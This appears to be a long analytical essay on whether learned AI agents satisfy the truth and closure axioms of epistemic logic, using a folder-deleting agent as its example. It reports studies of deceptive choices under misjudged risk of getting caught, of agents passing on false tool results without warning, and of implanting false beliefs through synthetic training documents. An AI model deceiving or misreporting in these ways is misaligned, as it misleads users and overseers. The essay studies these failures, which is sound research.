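The models adopted plausible false search results at rates from 41% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 83% (GPT-5.4 nano), and false arithmetic at rates from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the search questions. All four adopted the false answer about half the time and had override rates between 33% and 40%.

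It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to trust a tool over its own memory. Suppose a search tool is wrong once in 100 times and the model's memory once in five, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds are about 25 to 1 that the tool is right. The rates in the table apply only when the tool is wrong. If one search in 1,000 returned a false answer, a model with an adoption rate of 68% would pass on a falsehood from about 7 searches in 10,000.

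This defence is weaker when the agent has seen a reason to doubt the result. Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false. In some reasoning traces, the agent questioned the result and even stated the right answer, then gave the user the false one without a warning. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely gave such warnings. So an agent may not always believe the false answer it gives, but the user, or any program that reads the answer, sees it presented as settled.

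The experiment also shows why a designer can't rely on a question-answering test to judge an agent with tools. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own. With the altered code executor, they adopted the false result on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. When Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that needed two tools, average accuracy was above 98% when both results were correct and between 20% and 26% when both were false. The same models' calibration scores on questions answered without tools would not predict these drops.

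Agents adopted false arithmetic much more often when it came from a tool call than when the user supplied the same output. Telling the agents to verify results made them adopt fewer false ones from all three tools, and lowered accuracy only slightly when the results were correct. Labeling a search result as unreliable also helped every model tested, but someone has to know that the result is unreliable first.

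### How a false belief can survive more data

We might expect an agent to correct its false beliefs as it gains experience. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that it may never do so if its hypotheses are misspecified, meaning that none of them fits the truth. Let Q be the true probabilities of an action's consequences, and Q_θ the probabilities that hypothesis θ predicts. The hypotheses are misspecified if, for some action,

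*the smallest relative entropy between Q and Q_θ, over all θ, is greater than zero.*

Relative entropy is zero only if the two match exactly.

The agent's actions determine what data it sees. It adopts the hypotheses that best fit those data, then chooses the action that looks best under them. If it was already taking that action, it has no reason to change, so its behaviour is at a stable point. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed the theory of these points. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that if the behaviour of agents with misspecified models converges, it converges to a stable point of this kind.

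Xu and colleagues apply this to hallucination. Their agent can give a truthful answer, which feedback approves with probability t, or a fluent false one, which feedback approves with probability f. The agent can't represent t and f separately. It has one number, θ, for the chance that a fluent falsehood wins approval, and it assumes that the chance for a truthful answer is 1 − θ. If a share s of its answers are fluent falsehoods, the value that fits best is

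*θ = s × f + (1 − s) × (1 − t).*

Suppose that t is 0.9 and f is 0.7, so truthful answers win approval more often. An agent that always gives fluent falsehoods arrives at θ = 0.7. It wrongly concludes that truthful answers win approval only 30% of the time, and continues to give false ones. An agent that always tells the truth arrives at θ = 0.1 and continues to tell the truth, but it wrongly concludes that falsehoods win approval only 10% of the time. Repeating the same behaviour a million times would only make each agent more confident in its θ. The first agent would switch to truthful answers if they made up more than a third of its data, because θ would then fall below 0.5.

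In this model, the agent is certain to settle on truthful answers only if feedback approves them more than half the time and approves fluent falsehoods less than half the time. If feedback approves both less than half the time, the agent may never settle on either kind. For example, when the approval rates are t = 0.45 for truthful answers and f = 0.4 for falsehoods, whichever kind the agent always gives, the other looks better.

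The agent's false belief here is about what gets approving feedback. It may know the right answer to a question and still give a false one, so the model explains false answers better than it explains confident errors about the world.

Xu and colleagues' model of deception is more relevant because its agent misjudges a risk. A safe action is worth 10. A deceptive action is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent gets caught, so deception is the better choice only if the risk of getting caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100), or 0.45. The agent can consider only risks within an interval. If it deceives, its belief moves to the value in the interval closest to the true risk. An agent that can't consider a risk above 0.1 will settle on 0.1 even if the true risk is 0.8, and will keep deceiving however often it gets caught. If an agent never deceives, its data don't rule out any value in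 the interval.

The folder agent could get stuck in both ways. Suppose that it assumes a rate of false "done" lines between 1% and 25%, and that the true rate is 40%. If it checks the backups, its estimate will rise to 25% and stay there. If it deletes every folder that shows "done" and never opens a backup, it won't learn anything about the rate. So whether more data would correct a false belief depends on two things:

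| Is the truth among the agent's hypotheses? | Do its actions test the belief? | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | corrects the belief |
| yes | no | none, until the agent or somebody else tries something different |
| no | yes | moves the belief to the closest hypothesis, where it stays |
| no | no | none, and even new kinds of data would only lead to the closest hypothesis |

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Each run had 50 steps, and the model could see the outcomes of its last ten. The researchers varied how often honest and sycophantic answers received approval, and the models mostly behaved as predicted. They were reliably honest when feedback favoured honesty and sycophantic answers were usually rejected. They switched between honest and sycophantic answers most when both were usually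 rejected.

The deception experiment used system prompts to set the limits on belief. Models whose prompt made them overconfident chose the deceptive action almost every time, even as the chance of getting caught approached 100%. Models with a pessimistic prompt almost never chose it, even when there was no risk.

These results show that a prompt can make a model disregard ten recent failures. They don't show that ordinary training gives models such limits, because the limits came from the prompts and the models' weights stayed the same. A large network can also represent far more hypotheses than an agent with a single number. The theorem shows that a false belief can be stable under certain conditions, but applying it to a particular model requires showing that the model meets them.

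Xu and colleagues propose designing agents that can't form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions, such as their pessimistic agent. But an agent that must believe the risk is at least 90% when it is really zero also holds a false belief that data can't correct. A designer may well accept this error because it is on the safe side, but the truth axiom then no longer holds for statements about risk.

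### Whether models understand that "know" implies truth

The truth axiom also describes how people use the word "know". A model may understand this and still be wrong about whether a folder is backed up, or it may be right about every folder and still use "know" carelessly. The distinction matters when a designer puts the rule into words, such as "delete a folder only if you know that there is a backup".

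Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether language models can distinguish knowledge, belief and fact. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Their results for 24 models appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the main figures, with GPT-4o and everything released after it counted as newer:

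| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging "I believe that…" when the belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop in accuracy on "Mary believes that…" when the belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of a user who says he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks the model what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that this is a myth and doesn't acknowledge the user's belief. Zou adds that models designed for reasoning were also inconsistent.

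These errors concern belief, which doesn't require truth, but the models answer as if the user had asked whether the statement is true. On knowledge, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that most of the models lacked a firm grasp of the rule that only true statements can be known. They also reasoned inconsistently about nested statements, such as "James knows that Mary knows that p". This example takes only two applications of the rule. If James knows that Mary knows that p, then Mary knows that p, so p is true.

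This rule is hard to test. If a user says "I know that p" when p is false, and then asks whether he knows that p, a model could reasonably repeat his claim or deny it. Suzgun and colleagues therefore don't assume a single right answer in such cases.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026), a follow-up study, found that the weakness with beliefs depends heavily on wording. It tested 10 open-weight models on 500 true and 500 false statements, each in 18 wordings. The questions had the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", so the right answer was always yes. With the verb "believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". With "seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false.

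Nguyen and Salim think the models check the fact when they should report the belief. They asked another language model to classify a sample of the reasoning traces. On false statements, the models answered correctly 25% of the time when the trace mainly checked the fact, and 76% of the time when it didn't. For four verbs of belief, including "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, while requiring them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

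This is good evidence that the models can distinguish a user's belief from the truth when the instructions are clear. It weakens the case that KaBLE's results on belief show that models lack the concept. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge, because the 18 wordings didn't include "know" and Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models. So Dolan's report that most models from 2025 and earlier have a poor grasp of "know" still stands.

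A model can also learn a rule about such words without using it to reason about a speaker. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The models largely recognized that the sentences were odd, and accepted them much more often when the speaker was only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet. But when asked what a speaker might have in mind, they allowed for states in which they wouldn't have said the sentence themselves. In their reasoning traces, they often named Moore and applied a remembered rule. A model might similarly state that knowledge requires truth without applying this to its own claims.

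### What would settle the question for a given system

A designer might hope to prove that an agent's conclusions are true instead of testing them. Suppose that an agent acts on p only when it has proved p in a consistent formal system S that includes basic arithmetic. Its truth axiom is then "if S proves p, then p". By Löb's theorem, S can prove this axiom for a given p only if it can already prove p. Suppose that S does prove the axiom for some p, and add "p is false" to S. The enlarged system then proves that S doesn't prove p, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. So "p is false" contradicts S, which means that S proves p. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes the problem this causes for an agent that wants to build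 a successor. The agent can't prove in general that whatever the successor proves in S is true. The agent's proofs may all be sound, and someone using a stronger system may be able to show this, but the agent can't show it within S.

For a learned model, the designer has to compare its claims with the world. The designer first decides what counts as the agent taking itself to know p, such as stating p without a warning, giving p a confidence above 0.99, or acting on p. The designer then collects cases that pass this test and checks each one without relying on the agent or its tools. The relevant figure is accuracy on these cases rather than on all cases, because the guard lets the agent act only on those that pass.

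The cases also have to include the situations in which errors are likely. Suppose that 1,000 statements pass the test, with these results:

| Condition of the tool | Statements that passed | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 980 | 10 | 1% |
| Faulty | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |

If tool faults rose from 2% of these cases to 10%, the overall error rate would rise to about 7%, even though the model hadn't changed. The designer should therefore cause some faults deliberately, as Yang and colleagues did, and report the results separately. Some checks should also cover things the agent wouldn't discover by acting, such as the contents of backups for folders it would delete without looking.

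Counting errors can show that the truth axiom fails, or that it fails rarely in conditions like those of the test. To show by counting that the axiom always holds, the designer has to check every possible case. This is feasible for the screenshot reader if it sees only the forty standard images and the tool's messages are reliable. Nobody can do it for an agent that reads any web page, so the designer can only estimate that agent's error rate, and has to estimate it again whenever the model or its tools change.

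## Whether a learned model knows the consequences of what it knows

An agent can be right about every fact it has and still miss what follows from them. Closure, the axiom that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, then fails. It can fail only if "known" means something other than "true in every world of some set", because closure holds for any set of possible worlds.

An outside observer who ascribes knowledge, a learner that consults its version space, and a designer who asks whether observations settle a claim all work with sets of worlds, so closure holds for them. Closure does not hold for a guard that tests degree of belief. But on any of these four views, an agent with a learned model may act on whatever the model outputs, and nothing guarantees that those outputs are closed.

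### Conclusions the agent hasn't worked out

The possible-worlds definition makes every agent logically omniscient, so by this definition anyone who knows the axioms of set theory also knows every theorem that follows from them. But a student can know the axioms without knowing Cantor's theorem. Hawke and Özgün, in *Truthmaker Semantics for Epistemic Logic*, separate what a person actually knows from what an ideal reasoner with the same evidence could know. The possible-worlds definition suits the ideal reasoner but not the student.

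Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed awareness logic in 1988 to describe reasoners like the student. It calls the usual K implicit knowledge and adds a stricter kind:

*An agent explicitly knows p exactly when it implicitly knows p and is aware of p.*

Being aware of a statement means having it in mind, whether or not one believes it. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, give the example of a woman reading a cookbook who knows the colour of her phone but isn't thinking about it. The designer chooses which sentences the agent is aware of, and can include "p implies q" while leaving out q. Explicit knowledge is then not closed under implication, because the agent can explicitly know p and "p implies q" without explicitly knowing q.

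Kubono and Tojo point out that this definition can also credit an agent with too much knowledge. A student taking an exam has to decide whether an angle is 30 degrees, but she has forgotten the theorem about exterior angles and can't complete the proof. The answer still follows from geometry she implicitly knows, and the question makes her aware of the statement. Under the definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer.

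Their repair adds a second kind of indistinguishability, between worlds that differ only in statements the agent isn't aware of. The student can't tell the actual world from one where the missing step is false, and from that world she can't rule out one where the angle isn't 30 degrees. She explicitly knows only what is true in every world she can reach through such links, so she doesn't explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees.

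Some agents lack a concept they would need to understand a consequence of what they know. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker about William III of England, who knew that England could avoid war with France. That statement is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it can't". William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say that he knew the longer version.

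Awareness doesn't explain a chess player who knows the rules, sees the whole board and still misses a checkmate. Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi covered such cases in 1994 with algorithmic knowledge:

*An agent algorithmically knows p exactly when its algorithm, run on its local state, answers "yes" to p.*

The algorithm may also answer "no" or "don't know". It is sound if it answers "yes" only when K p is true and "no" only when K p is false. The truth axiom holds for a sound algorithm, but closure can fail. Suppose the folder agent has complete lists of 40,000 files and their backups, and its algorithm has ten seconds to compare them. Even if the lists show that every file has a backup, the algorithm answers "don't know" if time runs out, and the agent keeps the folder. With more time, the agent could delete the folder without any new observations.

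A language model that answers questions about its own context is also an algorithm of this kind, but nobody has shown it to be sound. It can therefore violate both axioms, by missing some consequences and accepting false statements.

### How small doubts add up

Closure also fails for an ideal reasoner if "known" means a degree of belief of at least 0.95. Let p be "the folder is backed up" and q be "deleting the folder loses nothing". The implication from p to q can fail because a backup may be unreadable. Suppose the agent's degrees of belief are these:

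| Is there a backup? | Would deletion lose nothing? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.90 |
| yes | no, because the backup is unreadable | 0.05 |
| no | no | 0.05 |

Belief in p is 0.95, because p is true in the first two rows. "If p, then q" is false only in the second row, so belief in it is also 0.95. Both pass the test, but belief in q is only 0.90.

It can't be lower. For q to be false, either p or the implication must be false, and the chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of the two chances. So

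*belief in q ≥ 1 − (doubt about p) − (doubt about "p implies q"),*

where doubt is 1 minus the degree of belief. If the designer instead measures the implication by the probability of q given p, the minimum is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, which also fails the test.

The loss grows with the number of premises. If an agent believes each of 100 independent statements to degree 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. Without assuming independence, the agent would have to believe each premise to degree 0.9995 to guarantee a probability of at least 0.95 for a conclusion that needs all 100.

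If a single premise p logically implies q, then q is true in every world where p is true, so q is at least as probable as p and passes any threshold that p passes. Closure therefore holds in the version that Rathke states for sets of worlds, in which E is part of F. The usual axiom fails because it treats "p implies q" as a second premise, which the agent may also doubt.

Two paradoxes come from the same arithmetic. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, each of 1,000 tickets has a 0.999 probability of losing, so an agent with a belief threshold of 0.95 believes of every ticket that it will lose. If its beliefs were closed, it would also believe that no ticket will win, although it is certain that one will. David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, involves no such certainty. In Hawke and Özgün's version, a historian knows every claim in her new book but recognizes that books of this length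 usually contain an error, so she isn't in a position to know that all the claims are true.

Kyburg denied that someone who believes each of several claims must also believe all of them together. A defender of K would instead say that the agent doesn't know that any particular ticket will lose, and that the historian doesn't know every claim if her evidence leaves room for a mistake. This keeps closure, but it means that both know much less.

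Hannes Leitgeb keeps both the threshold and closure by requiring more of a belief. As Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, explain his condition, a believed statement must stay above the threshold when the agent supposes any statement that it doesn't disbelieve. If the threshold is at least one half and the agent believes whatever is certain, a short argument shows that it can safely combine its beliefs:

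1. Suppose the agent believes A and believes B, but doesn't believe "A and B".
2. It then doesn't disbelieve "A and B are not both true", so both beliefs must stay above one half when it supposes this.
3. On that supposition, A and B can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.
4. At least one of them is therefore at most one half, which contradicts step 2.

In the lottery, the probability that ticket 1 will lose falls to one half if the agent supposes that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. An agent that leaves this possibility open can't believe that ticket 1 will lose, however many tickets there are.

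### Denying closure even for ideal knowers

Fred Dretske argued in 1970 that closure fails for a reason unrelated to limited reasoning or accumulated doubt. You see striped animals in a zoo pen marked "Zebras", and you seem to know they are zebras. If they are zebras, they aren't mules painted to look like zebras. But you haven't checked for paint, and painted mules would look the same. Dretske concluded that you know they are zebras but don't know that they aren't painted mules, even though you see that the first implies the second.

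On his account, knowing a statement requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives to it. The relevant alternatives to "these are zebras" might be horses and antelopes, which you can rule out by looking. The alternative to "these aren't painted mules" is that they are painted mules, which you can't rule out by looking.

Robert Nozick reached the same conclusion in 1981 with a different argument. On his account, you know p only if you would not believe p if it were false. If the animals weren't zebras, they would probably be some other ordinary animal, and you wouldn't take them for zebras. But if they were painted mules, you would still believe that they weren't, so you don't know that they aren't.

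This claim is more radical than the threshold claim because it denies closure even for a single premise, where probability preserves it. It also conflicts with K. Under K, if the painted-mule world is possible and looks the same, you know neither statement, and if it isn't possible, you know both.

Hawke and Özgün list Gail Stine, David Lewis and John Hawthorne as defenders of closure. Stine and Lewis explain the example by a change of context. In ordinary conversation, nobody considers painted mules, and you know both statements. Once somebody mentions painted mules, the standard for knowledge rises, and you know neither statement until you check. Closure holds within either conversation, and seems to fail only because we judge the first statement by the lower standard and the second by the higher one.

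Hawthorne replies that Dretske must reject one of two principles. The first is that someone who knows a statement also knows its obvious equivalents, and the second is that someone who knows two things together knows each of them. "These are zebras" is equivalent to "these are zebras and not painted mules", so if you know that the animals are zebras, the first principle implies that you know the longer statement. The second then implies that you know they aren't painted mules. The example of William III gives a reason to reject the first principle when someone lacks a concept, but a zoo visitor can understand what a painted mule is.

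Saul Kripke's dogmatism paradox raises another difficulty. If the folder is backed up, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading. By closure, an agent that knows the folder is backed up also knows that a later report denying this would be misleading, so it could apparently ignore the report. Defenders of closure can answer that the agent may no longer know this after a new report. With K, a report can't remove knowledge unless the agent forgets something or the situation changes, but the truth axiom guarantees that ignoring the report does no harm. A model that only takes itself to know lacks that guarantee, and if it reasoned this way, it would ignore the evidence that could correct it.

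### How far an implanted fact spreads

Researchers can test whether a model draws consequences by giving it a new belief and checking whether its related beliefs change too. They often use false facts, because a model could have learned the consequences of a true fact separately. These experiments test closure for what a model treats as settled, whether or not it is true.

The early results were poor. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that methods for changing a single fact in a language model often left related facts as they were. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 24 false facts, from the plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries) to the absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). They implanted the facts mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, in three ways:

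- A system prompt tried to convince the model.
- A direct edit to the model's weights replaced one attribute of a subject with another.
- Further training used 40,000 documents, written by a language model, that supported the false fact.

One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model used it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

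The false facts introduced through the prompt or further training mostly carried over to all three kinds of task, although the absurd ones influenced practical tasks less. Direct edits mostly failed. One model trained to accept the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

This is a clear advance on 2023, but it doesn't prove that the models worked out the consequences. The training documents came from long descriptions of a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. A model may therefore have read that hotter ovens wear out sooner, rather than inferred it. The results show that a belief can spread widely through a model, but not how much of that spread is inference.

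The trained models also didn't always treat a fact the same way. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. So there may be no single list of statements that a model treats as known, since this can depend on the task.

### Combining two stored facts

Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that a folder belongs to Ana and that Ana's backups are on server 3. To answer a two-hop question, such as which server holds the folder's backup, the model must combine the two facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines cases in which language models answer each single-fact question correctly but get the combined question wrong.

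Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the problem in a small model that they trained from scratch on invented facts, so that it couldn't have met the answers elsewhere. The model learned all the single facts. It also practised two-hop questions, but only with some of the facts. It then had to answer new two-hop questions:

| Had the model practised two-hop questions with… | Result on new questions |
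|---|---|
| both facts | perfect accuracy |
| only the second fact | accuracy rose later in training |
| only the first fact | near chance |
| neither fact | near chance |

The model had learned the facts in the last two rows as answers to single questions just as well as it had learned the others. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the model's eight layers, which process a question one after another. The lower layers found the link between the two facts (Ana, in our example), and the upper layers then had to look up Ana's server. But on single questions the lower layers found the answer themselves, so training mostly taught the upper layers to output it. The upper layers learned to look up a fact only if the model had practised on questions where that fact came second.

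One remedy was to train the upper layers on facts in the form they receive from the lower layers. Another was to send each question through the same layers twice, so that the model could look up the second fact with the layers it had used for the first. This looped design let the model answer all four kinds of question. The experiment shows that a model can store both premises and still be unable to derive the conclusion, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in current commercial models, which are far larger.

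The best-known earlier failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. Models trained on "A is B" often couldn't answer a question that started from B, although they could reverse a fact given in the prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a left-to-right model is trained to predict B after A, but a reversed question requires it to predict A after B.

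Newer training methods, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, can greatly reduce the problem. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that these methods work only if training makes the model predict both A and B. Their measurements of the models' internal states suggest that the models store the two directions separately. If so, the model answers correctly because it has learned both p and q, and it still doesn't derive one from the other.

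### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

The proof that single-premise consequences are safe assumes that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this assumption with questions about 160 short texts. Exactly one of three labels was right for each text. For some texts, the labels were that a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did.

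They compared Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities directly, with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The figures for Qwen in this table come from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer:

| Test | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 when adding the probabilities of a statement and its negation | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
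| Average total for the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Cases where a label got over 0.05 more than a statement it implies | 0% | 8.4% | 14.5% |

The last row measures single-premise closure. If a text's label is "neither", it isn't "contradiction", so "not contradiction" should get at least as much probability as "neither". When it gets less, a guard can accept the premise and reject its consequence. Qwen also gave a low probability to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

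Part of this incoherence comes from how researchers read off the probability. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average error for negations fell to 0.122. Li and colleagues had also switched off its step-by-step reasoning. They cite another comparison in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly complementary probabilities to a statement and its negation, so language models don't always make large errors on this test. But Jev did much better with negations than with three separate labels, which suggests that passing one test doesn't establish general coherence.

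Dies and colleagues measured beliefs inside 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters by training a classifier on their internal states. The classifier's probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but usually close. They then measured how well the beliefs met a graded version of Leitgeb's condition. For each belief, they calculated what share of the other statements the model didn't disbelieve left that belief above the threshold. For example, a model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

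The median model's average share was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Leitgeb's condition requires a share of 1. The threshold could also be as low as one third, because the classifier chose between true, false and neither, but the argument that stable beliefs are closed works only if the threshold is at least one half. The measure does seem to capture something real about the models. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than others of similar probability when a user repeatedly challenged them.

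### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is in France. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call such commitments epistemic obligations and measure how often models break them. They had nine leading models write proofs for 300 logic problems. In each step of a proof, the model claimed that one formula followed from earlier ones. They then gave the same model each step on its own and asked whether the formula followed.

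They report the results as an index from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect agreement between a model's proofs and its separate judgments. The index has a logarithmic scale, so the last column converts it to the share of proofs with at least one step that the model itself rejected:

| Model | Index | Proofs that clash with the model's own judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 20% |
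| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 54% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the figure for GPT-5.2 at nearly 40%, but they treat the index as if it were a plain proportion. Even 20% is a lot for problems that have fixed rules and don't depend on outside facts.

About 73% of the faulty proofs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote contained a step that it rejected when shown that step alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think models can often judge a small inference correctly but don't apply this ability while building a long proof. A second pass that asks the model about each step can therefore catch many of the errors. Errors in steps that the model still accepts when asked about them separately need an outside checker.

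Small error rates compound over a long proof, as they do in the threshold derivation. GPT-5.2 made a logical error in about 0.9% of its lines, the lowest rate of the nine models. If the errors were independent, a 100-line proof would be free of them only about 40% of the time.

Agreement between answers within one conversation is weaker evidence that a model accepts what follows from its earlier answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Removing one direction from the models' internal states eliminated at least 86% of this influence. After this removal, 16 of 19 models tuned to follow instructions still gave the same answers to at least 90% of questions asked on their own. A second answer may therefore agree with the first because of this influence, even if the model never worked out that one follows from the other.

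### Answering, acting and reasoning for longer

A model may fail to infer q when asked about it, as with the two-hop questions. It may also give q correctly when asked but not use it in another task, like the agents that could report two matching reservations and still cancelled one. The proofs with steps the models themselves rejected are a failure of this second kind.

Longer reasoning helps a great deal with combining facts, at least when there is an intermediate step to write down. In 2024, Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of separate invented facts. The models could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. Once a model has written down the intermediate answer, such as "Ana", it only has to recall one more fact. A reversed fact has no intermediate step, so there is less reason to expect extra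 reasoning to help.

The evidence on acting is mixed. Higher reasoning effort stopped gpt-oss-120b from cancelling most reservations when a second one existed, but the models that wrote inconsistent proofs were already designed to reason at length.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would lead a model to notice conflicts between an implanted belief and its other knowledge. They implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, told it to look for contradictions, and increased its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). This had almost no effect on how often the model stated the false facts. In one case, it mentioned that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. When it reached an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. The results show that a model may mention a conflict without using it to correct itself, though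 longer reasoning may still produce new consequences.

An assistant that knows it can't act after a conversation ends should infer that it can't send a reminder tomorrow, so its promises are a practical test of whether it draws such inferences. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether assistants do this when users ask for reminders, callbacks or later deliveries. When the models had to infer what their environment allowed, open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses and GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.4%. Telling GPT-6.1 Sol about its environment reduced its failure rate to 1.7%. When it had a scheduler, it scheduled an action for all but 1.2% of its promises. GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies, so its reported failure rates may be somewhat too low. It also differs from the small models in size and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement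 comes from longer reasoning.

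## What each failure does to a rule for acting

A learned model can treat a false statement as settled, and it can miss what follows from statements it has right. The harm from either failure depends on the rule that uses the model's answers. In the three rules below for the folder agent, "safe" means that deleting the folder loses nothing, and "harmful" means that it loses something.

```
Permission rule    if K(safe)          then delete
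Exclusion rule     if not K(harmful)   then delete
Asking rule        if K(safe)          then delete
                   else if K(harmful)  then keep
                   else                ask
```

The asking rule has the same form as a database specification that Halpern gives: answer "Yes" if you know the statement is true, "No" if you know it is false, and "I don't know" otherwise.

If K obeys the truth axiom, the permission rule never loses a file and the exclusion rule never keeps a folder needlessly. When the agent doesn't know either way, the permission rule keeps the folder and the exclusion rule deletes it. Halpern's small program with the hidden x behaves like the exclusion rule if its test becomes "not K(x = 0)". The agent then increases y forever if x could start at any value, but does nothing if x always starts at 0, because it knows this. Under an exclusion rule, an agent with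 less information does more. For example, if someone cuts off a log just before the line "backup failed", the folder agent deletes the folder.

### The same mistakes under each rule

When a learned model applies these tests, K(safe) comes out true whenever the model treats "safe" as settled. That can go wrong in four ways:

- The backup tool crashed after printing "done", and the model takes the deletion to be safe.
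- The line reports a failed backup of another folder, and the model takes it to be about this one.
- The agent has read that every folder on server 3 has a complete, readable backup, and that this folder is on server 3, but it doesn't put the two together.
- The agent has read that backups leave out videos, and that this folder holds the only copy of a video, but it doesn't put those together either.

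The truth axiom fails in the first two cases. In the last two, everything the agent takes itself to know is true, but closure fails. The results in this table follow from the three rules and the definitions of the axioms, and are not published findings.

| Mistake | Permission rule | Exclusion rule | Asking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth fails: the agent takes a harmful deletion to be safe | deletes; files lost | deletes; files lost, as they would be if it had no view | deletes without asking; files lost |
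| Truth fails: the agent takes a safe deletion to be harmful | keeps the folder needlessly, as it would if it had no view | keeps the folder needlessly | keeps the folder needlessly, without asking |
| Closure fails: the agent misses that deletion is safe | keeps the folder needlessly | deletes, correctly | asks a needless question |
| Closure fails: the agent misses that deletion is harmful | keeps the folder, correctly | deletes; files lost | asks; a correct answer saves the files |

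In the first row, the agent loses the files under both the permission rule and the exclusion rule, but without the false belief it would have kept them under the permission rule. In the second row, it keeps the folder under both rules, but without the false belief it would have deleted the folder under the exclusion rule. So, compared with having no view, a failure of truth lets harm through the permission rule and makes the exclusion rule block needlessly, whereas a failure of closure makes the permission rule block needlessly and lets harm through the exclusion rule.

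An exception is when a false "safe" replaces a correct "harmful", as happened when the network misread "done, 1 folder skipped". A better reader would have prevented that deletion even under the exclusion rule.

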